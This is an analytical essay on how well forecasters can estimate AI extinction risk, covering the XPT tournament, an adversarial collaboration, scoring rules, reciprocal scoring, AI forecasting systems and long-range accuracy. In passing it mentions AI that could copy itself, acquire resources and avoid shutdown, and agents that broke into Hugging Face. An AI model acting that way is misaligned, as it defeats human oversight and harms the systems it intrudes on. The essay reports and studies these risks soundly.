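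A survey after the XPT asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. On the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, a little more than a twofold difference. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the danger would come.

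### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism.

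The outcome being estimated was existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By this definition, a world in which AI rules over eight billion healthy people might not count.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups do not seem to have disagreed because of misunderstanding, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

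The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, that AI would have some very bad effect within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

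Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

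The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event. That person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents expected the answer to reduce their 22.7-point disagreement by only about 1.2 points.

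### Fixed beliefs or testable disagreements

Narayanan and Kapoor see the collaboration as support for their view that forecasters' estimates mostly reflect the beliefs they had when they entered the field. On this reading, the best available evidence would close about a twentieth of the gap between the groups' estimates, so the estimates mainly reflect how worried each group is.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before. Another reader accepted that explanation but thought it did not make the theory more reliable. This reader replied that a long argument is probably not a good one if it cannot persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions.

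Defenders of the estimates can point out that the sceptics in the project, though mostly unmoved by theory, said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would change their minds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are at least a partial demonstration, so asking the same 11 people again would be worthwhile.

The one-twentieth figure also understates how much evidence could change people's minds. It is an average over the outcomes participants expected, and each side mostly expected the future to confirm its own view, so a surprise would move people further. The institute notes that if people could expect a single question to settle a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

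The median expert's estimate in LEAP is five times higher after rapid progress than after slow progress, which seems to conflict with the finding by Rosenberg and colleagues that most questions about AI capabilities were weak cruxes. Both can be true if rapid progress leads worried and unworried people alike to raise their estimates substantially, since they would still disagree. Evidence about how AI behaves, and about how governments respond to it, has a better chance of resolving the disagreement.

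The sceptical reading therefore seems right for now, since a policymaker cannot tell from these studies whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth. But that reading is too pessimistic about the future, because most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030. Although those answers will not reveal the risk for 2100, they will show which group better understood how AI was developing.

The size of the probability may also matter less to some participants than the dispute suggests. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one sceptic wrote. In the XPT, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion after the tournament.

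### Averaging

A common response to disagreement is to average the estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most forecasters may share the same biases.

Simple statistics show how much that matters. Suppose each of *N* forecasters has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

If forecasters' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and the average keeps getting more accurate as more people join. Suppose each person is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the estimates are averaged on a logarithmic scale. With 100 independent forecasters, the average is typically wrong by only about 26%. If ρ is 0.5, it is typically wrong by a factor of five, and adding a million more forecasters would barely improve it.

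Nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors about AI extinction, because that would require knowing the errors. It is unlikely to be near zero, because the experts have read many of the same essays and the superforecasters have learned the same habits of caution. Combining the two groups might remove some errors peculiar to each, but the result would depend on how many of each the organisers invited, and there is no agreed way to choose those numbers.

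Shared errors may be an even greater problem for AI forecasters. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure. The models agreed much more closely than the XPT's participants did. But they have learned from much the same text, including the published estimates of human experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

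An alternative is to report what the evidence supports separately from what it leaves open. Lohn's brief for CSET, the Georgetown centre, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you know that one side has a star, and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which the brief calls belief, and at most four in six, which it calls plausibility. Averaging the two would hide that you have not seen three of the sides.

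## Whether a forecasting record can vouch for a rare-event estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that officials faced with such different estimates of AI extinction risk cannot settle the matter by trusting the forecasters with the best record on other questions. They reason that extinction by AI is unlike anything people have forecast before, that it is rare, and that its outcome may take decades to arrive. They support the point about rarity with a thought experiment whose mathematics we can check.

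### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

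Let *e* be G's floor, here 0.01, and *p* the true probability of an event. F and G differ only when *p* is below *e*. On those questions G's expected Brier score is worse by (*e* − *p*)², so the average loss over all questions, with the integral running from 0 to *e*, is:

∫ (*e* − *p*)² d*p* = *e*³/3

For the logarithmic score, the expected loss on such a question is about *p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*, and the average is:

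∫ [*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + *e* − *p*] d*p* = −*e*²/4 + *e*²/2 = *e*²/4

G therefore loses about 0.000025 per question on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. Luck matters far more, since F's own score typically strays from its average by about 0.5 on a single question with the first rule and 0.2 with the second. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing the difference is roughly:

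*N* = 2.7 × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is G's average loss and *V* is the variance of the gap between the two forecasters' scores. If F and G answer different questions, *V* is the sum of their separate variances, and *N* is about two billion for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score. As *e* shrinks, *N* grows in proportion to 1/*e*⁴ and 1/*e*⁶ respectively, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. Their figures are roughly right on their own assumptions, though the logarithmic one is too low.

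But they assume that F and G answer different questions, while tournaments usually give everyone the same ones. On a shared question with a true probability of 30%, F and G report the same number and get the same score whatever the outcome. So only the rare questions contribute to *V*, which falls to about *e*²/4 for the logarithmic score and *e*⁴/3 for the Brier score. The formula then gives about 11/*e*² and 8/*e*² questions, respectively. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the number of questions needed falls by a further factor of 100.

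| What F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, only those below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and on a mixed set of questions their ordinary mistakes would hide a loss as small as G's. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that someone with an excellent overall score may still exaggerate tail risks. Scoring the rare events separately would remedy this, and a determined organiser could gather a thousand questions.

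A simpler check uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the record is evidence that 1% was too high. The number of events needed for equally strong evidence is about three divided by the stated probability. That is about 800 for a forecaster who gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction in the XPT, and 30,000 for one who gives 0.01%. Related events provide less evidence, so 300 questions about the same war may be worth only a few independent ones.

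Some forecasters do behave like G. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, covers an autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasting programs. Of the prize-winning programs, 38% set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and those that did tended to score better. This is probably because a program sometimes misreads a question, and one mistake made with near certainty can cancel the points gained over a season. A minimum is a sensible precaution, but it makes a program's 1% forecast hard to interpret, since it may only mean "very unlikely".

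A forecasting record can show that someone exaggerates the risk of rare events in general, but not that their estimate of AI extinction is right. Someone who forecasts coups or bank failures well can work from counts of past ones, whereas AI extinction has no similar past events to count. Rarity is therefore less of an obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor think, but the lack of similar events is as serious as they say.

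### What the scoring rules reward

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range conflicts with their own footnote, since a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean. Overestimates are also usually penalised more than underestimates. If the mean is 0.1%, reporting 1% lowers the expected score by about 0.0067, while reporting 0.01% lowers it by about 0.0014. The tenfold overestimate is thus penalised nearly five times as heavily as the tenfold underestimate, and 100 times as heavily under the Brier score. Only a report of zero, or very close to it, brings the severe penalty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

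But all these penalties are tiny, so neither rule gives a forecaster much reason to think hard about whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%. That is a better criticism of scoring rules than the claim that they push estimates upwards.

Prizes can distort forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that a forecaster competing to be selected as the best can sometimes gain by misreporting. For rare events, the incentive is often to forecast too low. A contestant who says 0.1% about an event with a 1% chance will outscore a rival who honestly says 1% on that question 99 times out of 100.

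Letting forecasters choose their own questions also distorts their records. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 who wants to improve it should answer only questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%. An honest forecast of a 50% event has an expected score of 0.25, which would worsen the average. Anyone can score well on rare events. A person who gives a 1% probability to each of a thousand events that never happen gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

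A catastrophe can also prevent forecasters from being rewarded for predicting it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee does best by saying zero. A forecaster who cared only about their score would likewise put the risk of human extinction at zero.

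### Predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, lets organisers reward forecasters without waiting for the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two independent teams. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

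In one study, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. One group had no reward for accuracy, another was rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned more for matching a team of superforecasters. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. In a second study, teams of superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and converged on similar rankings of the policies.

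Karger and colleagues use an example about pandemic deaths over the next century to show how the method could fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three have chosen the same answer, none of them would gain by switching alone. They settle on the careful answer if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and if everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer.

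That second condition is hard to meet for AI extinction. The XPT's participants worked for months and ended up almost as far apart as they began. If careful people don't converge, the best way to predict their answers is to guess their prior beliefs, and those guesses are not evidence about the risk.

The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann describes a game in which players win by giving the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", since the partner probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This answer works for articles, but less well for an unusual argument that most people have heard and rejected.

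Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for questions whose answers can't be checked, and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He calls the results for reciprocal scoring very promising, but points out that people in the first study were trying to match the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they had reason to think better informed than themselves. Nobody knows which group to treat as better informed about AI extinction.

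In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors may have understood everyone's arguments and found the worrying ones unconvincing. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others share their opinions. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate who assumed everyone else agreed would have predicted them well.

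### The record on AI so far

The XPT also asked short-term questions so that researchers could later compare forecasters' accuracy with their views on extinction. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, but not on AI questions. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three tests, and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

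| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But AI improved faster than expected at everything, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four, and a single surprise of this size favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1.

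Benjamin Todd checked a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

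Todd had joined the LEAP panel and was more bullish than most of its members, but he also underestimated AI progress. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. The best models reached 94% by September. The experts' worst miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median answer was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

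Some AI forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. This is consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades to spread through the economy even if its abilities grow quickly.

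Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who trusts AI extinction estimates should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts, because past research had found that specialists forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. In the XPT, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the specialists were clearly better on AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting AI test scores doesn't carry over to extinction, then skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over either, and they lose their reason for preferring the forecasting experts.

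The AI experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress don't make their estimates of extinction more reliable. The XPT's climate specialists also expected their own field to advance faster than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps people who choose a field tend to believe in its technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, and this belief happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

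Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so the records could not help choose between a 0.1% and a 10% risk of extinction. The questions were also poorly suited to that purpose, since two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The no-change algorithm would give extinction a probability of zero, and no record of uneventful years could show whether that was wrong.

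More XPT questions will have answers in 2030, but AI extinction may still be decades away then, or may never happen. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger (who helped run the tournament), Atanasov and Tetlock recommend combining ordinary accuracy with reciprocal scoring. They accept that the gains in information may be modest and may not extend beyond a one-to-five-year planning horizon.

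### AI systems as forecasters

Since the summer of 2026, AI systems have been about as good at forecasting as the best people. The most direct comparison comes from ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI systems on a standard set of questions about the future. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast.

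The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. This was the main complaint in *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams, and that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten the market price by August, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

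Metaculus compares its best human forecasters with programs on new questions every season, which keeps its human baseline up to date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that AI could not compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he attributes AI's improvement to research that no person has time for, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Although he works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, he calls the tournament placings "exhibition results".

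Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens depends on chance. The results so far are consistent with that prediction. Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten that he had found no decisive refutation, and that the next two years should show who is right.

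### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The median forecast of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 comes from four AI models on the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The institute picks the four models that score highest on an index of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. According to *AIRO* (2026), each model does its own web research every week and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four answers. The questions cover AI catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population, catastrophes from any cause, the loss of human control, and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against people's intentions.

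| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Taken at face value, the first row implies that the yearly risk from AI between late 2027 and the end of 2030 will be about 14 times the risk over the next 12 months. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, less than half the models' figure.

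The institute also asks the models to predict the top score on the ability index six months ahead, and then to estimate the risk if progress is faster or slower than predicted. In September the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the upper quartile of its own forecast, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.42, enough to raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%. In March anyone will be able to check the prediction of 176, but not the factor of 1.42.

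The Forecasting Research Institute cites the models' parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as a reason to trust the models' estimates of catastrophe. That parity shows that the models can gather and weigh evidence about as well as skilled people when the evidence exists. But superforecasters' record doesn't show that their own estimates of extinction are reliable, so matching it can't show that the models' estimates of catastrophe are.

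AI forecasters could, however, answer thousands of questions about unlikely events that will soon be resolved, a task people find tedious. Checking a forecaster who gives 1% takes about 300 such events, and checking one who gives 0.47% takes about 640. A company could run both checks within months, and there would be no reason to believe a model that failed them about catastrophes. Even the 30,000 questions needed to check 0.01% are feasible, if enough independent events exist. A model that passed would have shown that its low probabilities match how often events like floods, resignations and bankruptcies happen.

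Alexander ran an informal version of the harder test. He asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Although he had praised such systems, he decided that the question was probably too unlike the ones on which they had proved themselves, and he kept supporting the campaign for the treaty. An official could make the same objection to the 6% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and one who doubted Alexander's motives could use it against him.

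## How forecasting accuracy falls with distance in time

AI forecasters could build a track record on thousands of small events within months, but their 6% estimate for an AI catastrophe is for 2050, and the XPT's forecasts run to 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor count this long wait as a barrier to judging forecasters, along with the rarity of such events and the lack of similar ones. In AI as Normal Technology, they accept that reciprocal scoring might get around the wait. But forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead the event is, for several reasons.

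Small errors in a forecast growth rate compound over time. If an economist expects 2% growth a year and the economy manages 3%, the forecast will be about 1% too low after one year. After 25 years the economy will be 28% larger than forecast, and by 2100 it will be about twice the forecast size.

New causes can also appear between a forecast and the date it covers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, expects that the Covid-19 pandemic spoiled many forecasts from 2015 on all sorts of subjects. Someone writing about AI in 2015 could not have allowed for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its inventors did not publish it until 2017.

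Finally, people learn slowly from long-range forecasts. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone who makes 25-year forecasts might get two rounds of feedback in a career. Making hundreds of ten-year forecasts at once doesn't help much, because the results all come in together and one surprise can make many of the forecasts wrong.

### Tetlock's first studies

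Tetlock began collecting political forecasts from experts in the 1980s and published the main results in 2005. Most forecasts were for one to five years ahead. Experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, government policy and economic indicators, and they did little better than experts from other fields. Tetlock later wrote, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

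Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed, although people often cite that remark as proof that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead. Tetlock's book also lacked the data to settle the question for longer periods, since only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

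Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters, but mostly with questions about the next six months. A chart that Open Philanthropy published with Luke Muehlhauser's essay on long-range forecasting shows ordinary forecasters doing no better than chance about 375 days ahead. Superforecasters did much better, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. The chart doesn't cover longer periods, while forecasts of AI extinction often run to 2100.

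### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which reports how forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 had turned out by 2022. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally.

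The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the base rate is a demanding comparison.

| Horizon | Bomb: base rate | Bomb: non-experts | Bomb: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
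|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, experts only matched the base rate at five years, when almost nothing had happened, but were much more accurate than it at 10 and 25 years. Their 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for the countries that went on to declare that they had a bomb (India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with 9% for the others. On borders, experts and non-experts both beat the base rate, and expertise made no difference. Their advantage shrank from about a third at five and ten years to roughly an eighth at 25.

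The nuclear specialists were also less alarmist than the non-experts. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring that it had a nuclear weapon, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. This is weak evidence against the idea that specialists always exaggerate the danger they study, although AI specialists give higher risk estimates than generalists do.

These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. They transfer poorly to AI extinction, because Tetlock and colleagues gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success by choosing subjects that change slowly and whose base rate over 25 years was between 5% and 25%. Tetlock and colleagues list other weaknesses, including small samples and a scale that moved in steps of ten percentage points. Forecasters could not enter a risk of 3%, for example, and 65% of all answers were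 zero as a result of the scale.

Of the questions the 1997 group forecast, the closest to extinction was whether a nuclear war would happen within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The proliferation experts gave 5% for ten years and the non-experts gave 13%. No nuclear war has happened, so the experts have the better score. But for 100 years the experts gave 40% and the non-experts 42%, so trusting the experts because of their ten-year score would barely change the estimate for the century.

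The experts' better record is also fragile. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the experts would have scored worse than everyone else if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. We see only one run of history, so nobody can tell whether the experts judged the risk well or were lucky.

### Vague predictions and easy questions

Muehlhauser looked for other collections of long-range forecasts and commissioned a study of them, but concluded that he could learn little from them. Many old predictions are too vague to check. One, from 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that a chess computer might or might not meet. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370), but forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Public estimates of AI risk, such as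 Lina Khan's, often have the opposite problem, because they include a clear probability but don't clearly define the outcome.

Forecasting websites hold far more data, and their average scores show no consistent loss of accuracy with distance. Rethink Priorities analysed about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the distant ones did better. On Metaculus the scores got slightly worse with distance, from 0.151 to 0.169. Open Philanthropy found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy in its 743 scored forecasts about its grants, though only 13% of its forecasts looked four or more years ahead.

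Forecasts about AI also show no clear decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Prieto (2023) studied a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with horizons from six months to more than six years, in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the estimated effect of horizon on accuracy was indistinguishable from zero.

This is probably because people ask different kinds of question about the distant future. "Will there be a city on Mars in ten years?" looks further ahead than "Will this bill pass by Friday?" but is much easier to answer. In the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a former trader on prediction markets noted that the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, while nobody can predict a coin toss at any distance. How accuracy changes with distance in time therefore depends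 heavily on which questions the organisers choose.

One way around this is to compare forecasts made at different times on the same question. niplav did this for both sites in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* and found that forecasts improved as the resolution date approached. But part of that improvement occurs simply because less time is left for the event to happen. Suppose an earthquake has a 20% chance of striking a region in any given year. If eleven months pass without one, the chance for the rest of the year falls to about 1.8%. The forecaster can now be much more confident, and will usually score better, without having learned anything about earthquakes.

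niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guessing. Depending on the site and the curve, the answer for all forecasts together ranged from one day to 18 years, and one method of comparing forecasts within questions gave an average of 10²¹ years. These data cannot tell us where foresight ends. They also contain almost nothing at the distances that matter here. When the writer of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* checked, there were only eight questions on which anyone could score Metaculus five years before the answer.

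Rethink Priorities did find that, over longer periods, things consistently happened less often than forecasters expected. This gives the sceptics some support, since forecasts of AI extinction may also be too high. The best-fitting adjustment for PredictionBook forecasts more than five years ahead was to multiply the probability by 0.86 and subtract 11 percentage points, which turns 50% into 32%. But it turns 10% into minus 2%, so it is useless for small risks. Rethink Priorities itself advises caution with these adjustments.

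### From a century to a year

Estimates for 2100, 2070, 2050 and 2030 are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk is the same every year, and *h* is the yearly risk, the chance that the disaster happens at least once in *T* years is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

The term (1 − *h*)^*T* is the chance of getting through every one of the years. A yearly risk of 1%, for example, adds up to 63.4% over a century. To go the other way, from a cumulative figure to a yearly one:

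*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

The table applies this to estimates from earlier sections. The outcomes differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Outcome | Cumulative risk | Constant yearly risk | Same rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.039% | 0.39% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 5% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
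| LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% of people die, by 2050 | 2% | 0.084% | 0.84% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.075% | 0.75% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Over 1.0% | Over 10% |

Hubinger's figure implies a yearly risk about 27 times that of the XPT's experts, although "10%" and "3%" sound fairly close.

The formula also requires the forecaster to be sure of the yearly rate. Someone who thinks that 0.1% and 1.9% a year are equally likely has an average estimate of 1%, but should put the risk over the century at about 47%, not 63%. The lower rate would make survival very likely, and the higher one can't push the risk above 100%.

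A constant yearly risk may be a fair approximation for nuclear war, since the weapons exist and conditions change little from year to year. The proliferation experts' average forecasts imply a yearly risk of between 0.5% and 0.7% at every horizon. A constant risk is a poor assumption for AI, because most of the feared systems do not exist yet. The risk is presumably very low until somebody builds them, high for a while afterwards, and lower again if people learn to control them. The XPT's experts seem to have expected a similar pattern. Their medians imply a yearly risk of 0.0025% up to 2030, which rises to about 20 times that from 2030 to 2050 and then falls slightly.

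Suppose the chance of someone building superintelligence is 5% each year, and that its arrival carries a single, immediate 10% risk of extinction. The total risk after *T* years is then:

*P* = 0.1 × (1 − 0.95^*T*)

This gives a risk of 4.0% for the first decade and 9.8% by 2100. The total can never exceed 10%, because the danger comes only once. Someone who saw the 4.0% and assumed a constant rate would expect 26% by 2100, nearly three times too much. Working backwards from the 9.8% with the same assumption would give 1.4% for the first decade, about a third of the right figure. Officials who spread a century's risk evenly could therefore badly underestimate the risk their own government faces.

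### Deadlines within the decade

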